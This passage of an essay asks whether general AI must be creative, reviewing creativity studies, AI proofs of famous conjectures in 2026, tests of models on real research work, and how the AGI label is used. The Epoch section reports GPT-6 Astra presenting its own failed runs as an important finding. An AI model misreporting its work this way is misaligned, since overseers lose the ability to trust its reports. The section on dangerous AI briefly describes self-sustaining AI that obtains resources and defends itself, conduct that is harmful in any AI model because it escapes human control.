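Even if no ability is necessary, some could matter more than others. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares general intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many features, though no single feature is required of every member, and causes such as common ancestry keep the features together. General intelligence would likewise be a set of abilities together with whatever keeps them working when conditions change. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that a list of abilities is never complete and that a collection of narrow skills may not add up to general intelligence. Reynolds's account answers this concern by holding that the abilities form a whole because they support each other.

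Reynolds therefore wants to give more weight to abilities that other abilities depend on. One way to find them is to weaken an ability and see what else gets worse. If a system's reasoning deteriorates, its mathematics, reading and planning will get worse too, so reasoning is central. Researchers can't ethically weaken people's abilities, so Reynolds starts with provisional weights for the ten abilities in the Hendrycks framework, based mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14%, processing speed 6%, and memory storage and retrieval 7% each.

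Reynolds objects to equal weights because a system that can't store any memories is "missing something constitutive", but these new weights penalize that system less. With everything else perfect, it would score 90% under equal weights and 93% under the new ones. Reynolds would catch the problem only with a separate test of whether the system remembers what someone taught it days earlier. The new weights also reduce the penalty for lacking creativity. The fluent but unoriginal system, which loses at most 3 points under equal weights, would lose about 2.

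The underlying idea is better than the numbers, and researchers could apply it directly to creativity by impairing a model's ability to produce unusual ideas and then retesting its planning, reasoning and social skills. Fourati observes that people with an extreme deficit in one broad ability usually have serious trouble functioning, so a large drop elsewhere wouldn't be surprising. If the other scores fell, creativity would deserve a high weight, although a system that scored highly on everything else without it would evidently be an exception.

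Reynolds assesses one system at a time and does not focus on the population around it. Creativity would matter far more across a whole population, because people can only pass on and improve ideas that somebody has already had.

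## Whether current AI systems fail at creativity

Whether AGI must be creative matters in practice only if AI systems lack creativity. By late 2026, language models outscored the average adult on many short tests of original thinking and had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. They did much worse at judging open-ended work, and different models often produced the same ideas.

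### Average adults and the most creative ones

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026), the largest comparison of people and models, compared several models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, which involves naming ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. A program scores the list by how rarely the words appear in similar contexts, so "cat, dog, horse" scores lower than "cat, algebra, thunder". GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth had a higher average still.

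If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still fall short in that second comparison. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Tests that use chains of associated words show a similar gap between the top human and model scores. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found no significant difference between leading models and a representative sample of American adults, but the best human score was 0.850 and the best model's was 0.825. The human data included professional actors, whom the researchers treated as a more creative group. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models beat people by an average of 0.037 points on eight tests of creativity with language.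 The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but small enough that many of the scores overlapped.

In other comparisons, people did better than the models. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews this research, calls the findings contradictory and attributes this to differences in method, the varying state of the human participants and rapid change in the models. Several studies in which models beat the average person also found a small group of highly creative people who consistently beat the models.

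If AGI is defined by the abilities of typical adults, the relevant benchmark is the average human score, which models have reached on these tests. However, the tests are narrow. A list of unrelated nouns is original but not useful, and the standard definition of creativity requires both. A model's score on such a list also often doesn't predict how well it writes stories or comes up with scientific ideas.

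### Combining unrelated things

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, make that criticism and offer a harder test, called KOMBINE. They have since updated the paper to include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Each of the three tasks starts with two things picked at random:

- For an association, the model links them by a chain of true statements. One Claude model got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted the Milky Way's swirls in *The Starry Night*.
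- For an analogy, it finds a parallel between them and uses it to invent something. Given a blue whale and a mattress, another Claude model noted that barnacles live on a whale's skin much as dust mites live in a mattress cover. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model proposed a drone that grooms whales.
- For a blend, it finds a description that fits both and merges them into a new concept. From Adam Smith and bacteria, a third model produced a "market colony" that coordinates through local signals and divides its labour.

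Schapiro and colleagues gave the test to 35 models and to 75 English-speaking adults recruited online. They screened out people who seemed to be using AI. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a valid connection.

| Task | People | Average of the 35 models |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 22.1% | 59.0% |
| Analogy | 32.9% | 53.4% |
| Blend | 12.8% | 43.4% |

Nearly every model beat the human average on every task. Some of that lead comes from knowledge. A person who has never heard the song "Vincent" can't use it to reach the Milky Way, however imaginative they are, and people might have done much better with a search engine. The human participants also scored zero for anything they skipped. Language models judged the answers, and even when all three judges agreed, human raters agreed with them only 75% of the time.

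The models' main weakness was finding a description that fits two different things. When they found one, they described a coherent new concept 97% of the time. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of photosynthesis. Only one of the leading models succeeded, describing an activating agent that makes inert substances rise into a structured, energy-rich product. Scientists need the same skill to recognise two phenomena as cases of one principle, as Einstein did with gravity and acceleration.

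### Different models with the same ideas

A good idea is less valuable if every other model produces it too. The 35 models generated 2,070 concepts across the analogy and blending tasks, and one in five shared at least two properties with a concept that another model generated from the same starting pair. For example, when asked to blend opera with documentary film, one model produced a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera", both of which would use archive footage and have performers sing real testimony.

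The figure of one in five depends on what counts as the same idea. About 65% of the concepts have a match if one shared property is enough, but only about 2% do if three are required. Some overlap is also normal among people, as when Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus. More tellingly, Schapiro and colleagues found far more overlap in blends (37%) than in analogies (under 3%), so overlap depends heavily on the task. Two models from the same company were also more than twice as likely to match as two from different companies, although OpenAI's models were an exception.

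Jiang and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, and almost all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Any one of these metaphors might pass as mildly poetic.

Asking one model for more ideas runs into the same limit. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that only about 200 of the 4,000 short research ideas a model wrote on each topic were distinct. A company that runs a million copies of a model therefore gets much less variety than it would from a million people.

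### Fiction in blind comparisons

Readers may mark a story down because they know a machine wrote it, so the fairest comparisons hide the author. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates and students of elite writing programmes and three leading AI systems wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Then 159 readers, 28 of them trained writers, compared the human and AI passages in pairs.

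When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, while other readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the trained writers preferred the AI passages for both.

The second result shows that a 2025 model could write prose that experts admired. It is much weaker evidence about originality, because imitating an established author is close to the opposite of finding a new voice, and 450 words are too few to reveal a stock plot. The system described in the section on capability profiles, which writes clear prose but predictable stories, might do well on this test.

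### Research ideas before and after the experiment

That hypothetical system could also do well on a test of scientific ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) gave models 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force of nature, and asked for one idea after another. Each idea had to answer the question and differ from the model's earlier ideas. The score was the number of ideas the model gave before one failed either requirement, which ended the run.

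GPT-4o averaged about 10 ideas per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18, and 31 to 35 when it could reason at length before answering. Models that did well on general questions tended to do well on scientific ones (a correlation of 0.76), but the rankings differed. Scores also varied widely from one question to the next, especially for stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience. Teams of models produced more ideas than any single model.

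These results are a reason not to give creativity a single row in a capability profile, since an average would hide such differences. But they are weak evidence of originality. An idea needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 and had to be new only relative to the same model's own list, so a system could score well by reciting textbook methods. The 30 model variants that Mathur and colleagues tested are also much older than the systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

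In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a research idea, and an AI system produced ideas on the same topics. The experimenters put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 researchers then rated them without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

An idea can look exciting on paper and fail in practice, so the same three researchers ran a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an AI or human idea to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. After the ideas were carried out, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and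 the human ideas scored higher on many of them.

So the reviewers in the first study saw novelty but could not tell whether the ideas would be useful. If creativity requires both novelty and usefulness, the first study overstated the models' creativity. The second study was small, covered one field and used ideas from 2024 models, so it is better evidence about how to test research ideas than about how good models' ideas are now.

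### The refuted Erdős conjecture

Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, with no need for an experiment. The remaining questions are how new the idea was and whose it was.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 square grid with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. Larger, finer grids can have more such pairs per point because the unit distance occurs in more directions. With a spacing of one-fifth, a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at exactly one unit, instead of 4. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a well-chosen grid.

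In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro refuted a conjecture by Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the result as the solution to one of the central open problems in its field. The model didn't pose the problem, but it can't have copied the answer from the literature, so the result scores highly for surprise in Simonton's terms.

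### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. A standard method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP.

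The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the texts that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The code was neither of the two that specialists would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness".

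That is strong testimony, since few people were better placed to recognise a familiar idea. But it was a first impression of a paper that, as far as Aaronson could tell, no human had yet understood, and someone may still find earlier work that the code builds on. Moshkovitz also suspects that a more natural proof exists. People were making their own progress as well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

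The proof was also very badly written. Moshkovitz could not read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state what one key component achieved, it had to assemble the answer from claims scattered across the paper. A mathematician who had this idea could normally explain it, and explanation is part of what Deutsch wants from a creative mind. But Astra's answer suggests models can explain such work when somebody asks the right question.

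### The 3-SAT algorithm

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once, when each condition involves three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Other researchers then used this proposal, called the exponential time hypothesis, to argue that many more problems are hard.

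OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in late October 2026 that their models had refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows roughly as

n × (log log n) / √(log n),

and because the fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, no fixed c can survive. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and any constants ignored, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables and reaches one-half only at about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow writes in a later post, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version will ever beat the method that engineers already use. The idea is valuable for what it says about computation, and hardly at all for solving 3-SAT.

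*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) is the year's clearest case on the question of who had the idea. It states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after writing 14 million tokens, or around ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

Blind search can't explain the result, even with ten million words of trial and error. An argument with only 100 steps and ten options at each could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so the model must have been good at choosing which ones to try. "No human input" describes the search for the algorithm, but the target had already been famous for 27 years. Two rival companies' models also reached similar results at nearly the same time, which could be another case of different models producing similar ideas, or could have happened because the field was ready for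 the discovery.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge's account

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 and described in a letter how the work had gone. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the letter in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

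Alpöge was already combining two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and then steered the work towards a realistic situation that resembled it. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude contributed much of what made the approach succeed.

One of Claude's suggestions shows what that involved. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system long ago, and one proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression reaches zero at the same point. For example, x² reaches zero twice at x = 0. Multiplicity is normally detected by differentiating, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions with certain symmetries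 from one setting to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Stepanov's argument and theta lifts both already existed, so by Boden's categories this looks like combination, though of a very high order. Alpöge's timeline starts with one of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the proof took about six weeks and built on another company's AI.

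The proof is certainly correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the formal version, about 17 million lines, passed every check, including one by a second, independently written checker. But people do not yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide to the argument still takes thirteen steps on trust from the formal version.

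People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. This result therefore avoids a fair objection to the other results. If a company tries thousands of open problems and announces the ones its models solve, the list may reflect which problems happen to suit AI more than how creative the models are. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035.

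### Research without an answer key

The same generation of models looks much less impressive at the everyday work of a research office. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a project or designing a graphic, and grades the results by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

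The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow but included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

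Newer models had the same problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

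A system may rely on its first attempt only out of habit, and telling it to write ten drafts might fix that. Preferring weaker work is a more serious problem, because if one draft in ten is excellent and the system can't tell which, writing ten gains nothing. In mathematics, the model's own taste matters less because a proof checker can reject every bad attempt, but nothing comparable exists for a research plan or a chart.

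Another October study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), seems to contradict Epoch's results. It tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Models and human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt by any of the 24 experts on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

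The two findings are compatible if models do better when they get feedback. TasteVal measured how far models got by repeatedly running an experiment and using the result to choose the next one. Epoch's staff judged finished work, for which the model had to decide by itself what was interesting and when the work was good enough. TasteVal also left the coding to a separate agent, so a mistake like the one that ruined 22% of Astra's runs would have been less likely to count against the model's judgement. Still, choosing good experiments is a substantial part of scientific creativity, and a critic can no longer say that models are bad at it in general.

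### Posing questions and founding theories

People posed the questions behind all of these mathematical results, between 17 and 167 years before a model answered them or helped to. The most recent question is a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, which Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls posing with Andris Ambainis in 2009. They already saw why a proof would matter, because they had worked out that if the conjecture was true, quantum computers could have no enormous advantage at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. AI supplied the proof in November 2026.

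Asking such a question is creative work in its own right. Khot's conjecture has shaped two decades of research, although no one yet knows whether it is true. The exponential time hypothesis is also unproven, and it has helped researchers connect dozens of problems that had seemed unrelated. No AI system has posed a question with that kind of influence, but this is unsurprising, because influence takes years to build and the models that might be strong enough to pose one are only months old.

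Asking questions and answering them also overlap. To prove a hard theorem, a system has to pose smaller questions of its own, decide which are worth pursuing, and sometimes define a new object, such as the code in the Unique Games proof. But models haven't shown that they can look at a whole field and notice that its researchers have been asking the wrong question.

Founding a theory, as Einstein did, requires that and more. Models trained only on old texts have not reinvented relativity, but they are too small for their failure to be strong evidence. Fortnow still believes that settling whether P equals NP will take new techniques that AI won't devise on its own. He has also stopped predicting what AI will prove next, because he did not foresee that models would be finding proofs themselves within five years.

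Several complaints about AI creativity are out of date. The best models can produce ideas that are new to them, and they do at least as well as typical adults on short tests of everyday originality. In mathematics, they have gone well past the professional standard and produced work that changes a field, which hardly any people ever do. Outside mathematics, the evidence that they can do original work at a professional standard is mixed, and they produce less varied work and judge open-ended work less well than ordinary professionals do.

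Nobody yet knows whether models are unable to pose important questions or don't pose them because companies train them mainly to answer questions. One way to find out would be to give a model a field's literature, ask it for ten conjectures, mix them with ten from specialists, and see which ones other researchers choose to work on over the next few years.

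## How the AGI label is used and how its standards have shifted

How much creativity should count towards AGI depends partly on what people use the label for. A company signing a contract wants to know when its rights end, a safety official wants to know which systems could cause a disaster, and someone who hears a public announcement wants to know what the system can do. A system that never had an original idea might earn $100 billion or shut down a power grid, but still disappoint people who expected it to discover new physics.

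### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Under its 2018 charter, AGI means systems that are highly autonomous and do better than people at "most economically valuable work".

A creative gap makes that definition only slightly harder to meet. If tasks that need original ideas account for 20% of the value of all work, and a system fails every one of them, it has to outperform people at more than 62.5% of the remaining work, measured by value, to reach a majority of the total. A system that is better than people at nearly everything else would easily exceed that share.

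The charter's wording is too vague for a contract because it doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

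Creativity matters to a profit test only if customers pay for it. A system could make $100 billion by writing routine software and answering customer complaints. A program that could only trade stocks might also pass, though nobody would call it general. And a highly creative system could fail if competitors sold similar systems so cheaply that nobody made much money.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

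A lack of creativity could have mattered to this panel, depending on the standard it used. Under the profit test, the experts would have needed financial forecasts rather than tests of originality. Under the charter, they would have had to decide, for example, whether a system outperforms a scientist if it does everything except choose what to study. Microsoft would have had a financial reason to argue that such a system doesn't. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed, but their announcements didn't state the definition.

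Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that the term no longer had any contractual effect. A lack of creativity therefore can't affect these payments any more, because they no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI.

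### Dangerous systems that might not be AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several other kinds of advanced AI, which could arrive before or after it. The last column below is a judgement about how much originality each kind needs.

| Kind of AI | What it could do | Does it need to be highly creative? |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Probably not |
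| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids | Probably not |
| Self-sustaining AI | Keep itself running indefinitely, obtain resources and defend itself | Probably not |
| Recursive AI | Carry out all the research needed to build much better AI, without human help | Unclear |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in almost every area of thought | Yes |
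| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people | Only if creative tasks exceed the small share it may fail |

A cyberattack can succeed with techniques that other attackers have already used. Finding an unknown flaw in a program takes some ingenuity, but a system can try thousands of variations and see at once which ones work. An AI trying to stay online would face unfamiliar problems, such as a closed account or a broken server, but it could solve most of them with everyday problem-solving.

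AI that does its own research is harder to judge. Much of the progress in language models has come from training larger models on more data and tuning known methods. An unoriginal system could do much of this work, since each experiment produces a score that shows whether a change helped. Claude Opus 5.5 has already chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight AI research tasks. But some advances required a new idea, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models use. A system that could only vary known methods might improve quickly for a while and then stall.

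People could also supply the ideas. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 coming up with ideas, and AI does everything else a hundred times faster. The project now takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast. If coming up with ideas takes 50 of the 100 days, research goes only about twice as fast. A creative gap limits the acceleration, but governments could still have far less time to react than they expected. Such a system wouldn't be recursive AI, because it would need human help, but it could create many of the same dangers.

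Requiring creativity for AGI could weaken a safety rule that applies only to AGI, because an unoriginal system that could attack a power grid would be exempt. A better rule would name the dangerous abilities and require direct tests for them. The AGI score in the Hendrycks framework is a poor guide even to job losses, because Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict automation.

### The declarations of September 2026

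OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

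Brockman was similarly vague about which model would count as AGI. In an interview before the launch, he said that OpenAI would pass most people's threshold for AGI with Astra, the model before it or the model after it, according to 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. He has also said that AI still needs people for judgement, taste and deciding what counts as good, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型，赚钱也得让路*. Creative work depends heavily on taste, so Brockman seems to think that AGI may have arrived despite some creative gap.

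Jensen Huang's declaration a few days later was more direct. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that it was his second that year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang's company makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, so he had a commercial reason to praise it. He could still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to ask how he defines AGI.

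The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also finds that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so it compares Astra with many proposed tests. Some of these need little originality. In one, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in another, it must enrol at a university and pass the same courses as the other students.

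Astra's results were very uneven:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (working out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments) | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working at a computer's command line) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench (automating workflows) | 41.4% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different test setups. Astra got the higher score when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person in a human sample on 96% of the levels. The test requires guesses that are new to the system, though only small ones, and the organisation that runs it warns that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI.

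These percentages aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and most of the scores are given without a human score. Still, the two lowest scores are for practical computer work, which doesn't obviously need much originality. If Astra isn't AGI, a lack of creativity may not be the main reason.

The comparison provides little information about creativity itself. For the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers can't explain, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warns against combining the abilities of different systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a more capable internal model, so it isn't evidence that Astra could have produced one. The same applies to the discoveries other unreleased models made later in the year. A company that announces AGI needs to either have one system with all the required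 abilities or say that the label applies to several systems working together.

Some early critics did mention creativity. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" and lists open-ended invention among the things it had not yet shown. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel's first complaint is an odd reason to deny that a system is AGI, since matching a skilled researcher at everything would more than meet most definitions. The second is more relevant, but it is one user's impression after two weeks.

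Listeners may assume that an AGI is creative, however the term is defined, so Brockman could have avoided much of the confusion by saying that Astra outperformed people at certain kinds of work but still needed them to judge the results.

### Creativity as a criterion since 1955

People often accuse critics of AI of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder each time a machine does what the critics asked for. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" and say the criteria shift as AI masters new tasks, "from mathematics to art".

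Creativity was one of the field's original goals. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in their proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The last of the seven aspects of the problem they listed was "randomness and creativity". They suggested that creative thinking might differ from "unimaginative competent thinking" by including some randomness, which intuition would have to guide. Rochester also planned to study how a machine could show originality in solving problems.

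The Dartmouth proposal listed creativity as a topic to study but set no standard for it, so it doesn't show that intelligence requires creativity. Its phrase "unimaginative competent thinking" even suggests that a mind could be competent without being creative. But because the proposal already included creativity, it would be unfair to say that critics invented the criterion after machines had met all the others.

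Creativity later became a common example of what would be hardest for machines. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named creative intelligence as one of three main obstacles to automating jobs.

Three years later, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that astonished professional players. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him it was creative. Hassabis was more cautious in a 2018 lecture, where he distinguished finding new strategies within Go, which AlphaGo had done, from inventing a game as good as Go, which it could not do.

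Image generators provoked a different reaction. In 2022, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using Midjourney. Many artists were furious, but few argued that the picture was too poor to win. They objected that Allen had not really made it, or that the software had learned from artists' work without their consent. The US Copyright Office later refused to register the picture because Allen would not disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated. The ruling was about human authorship, not whether the software was creative.

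By 2026, standards for AGI were diverging on the importance of creativity. Hassabis wanted AGI to be capable of discoveries like Einstein's, but his company's latest framework left creativity off its list of faculties, though an earlier one had included it.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Suppose a pupil scores 60 on an exam with a pass mark of 50. If the examiner then raises the pass mark to 70, the pupil has a right to complain. But if the examiner discovers that the pupil had seen the questions in advance, it is fair to set a new exam of the same difficulty. The required ability hasn't changed, but the first exam was poor evidence of it.

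Chess is the standard example of a test that turned out to be poor evidence of general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Chess then became less important in debates about intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article also reports Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss a skill as mechanical once a machine has it, to keep humans special. That may explain why some people changed their minds about chess, but the failed prediction also gave them a good reason to.

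Hofstadter had a similar surprise with music. He had thought a program would need something like a life of its own to write music as moving as Bach's. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by a human imitator and one by David Cope's program EMI, and picked EMI's as the real Bach. EMI analysed a composer's scores and recombined patterns from them, so much of its inventiveness came from Bach. Imitating a great composer was therefore a poor test of whether a machine had a musical imagination of its own.

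Anyone who replaces a test should be able to name something that a system still can't do after passing the old one. The new test should also apply to people. Short tests of divergent thinking meet the first condition for replacement, because a model's high score often doesn't predict how well it writes stories. Asking for a good story instead is fair if an ordinary person's story would also pass.

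The reaction to image generators partly shifts the question from what a machine can produce to whether it has intentions. Someone who said a machine could never make a prize-winning picture was wrong, and would be moving the goalposts by now requiring conscious intentions. But many people cared about the artist's intentions long before image generators existed, and Ada Lovelace argued in 1843 that a machine could not originate anything. People who have always held either view are not moving the goalposts, though they may still be mistaken.

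The examples of creativity used to judge AI have become far more demanding, but they come from different people with different purposes, so they don't show that any one critic raised their standard. In 2012, Adams and colleagues hoped that a human-level system would form new concepts when it needed them. Riedl's 2014 test accepted stories no better than an amateur's. Marcus and Brundage asked for Pulitzer-quality books in 2024, and by 2026 people were debating whether AI could rediscover relativity. Hassabis has asked for an AI-invented game as good as Go since at least 2018, so if that standard is too high for AGI, it was too high then as well.

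Some people have probably raised the standard. Anyone who once said that AI would be creative when it solved a great open problem, and now says that only posing the problem counts, has done so. So has anyone who used to compare AI with ordinary people and now requires it to match Einstein. These new demands may be reasonable.

Standards for AGI have also loosened. Musser observes that researchers used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep the two separate, whereas AI companies now try to remove it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while even a clumsy language model is general because people can ask it to do almost anything. This view usefully separates breadth from skill, but it requires so little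 skill that a system could be AGI while writing terrible stories and failing at most jobs. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is looser still because it has no testable requirements.
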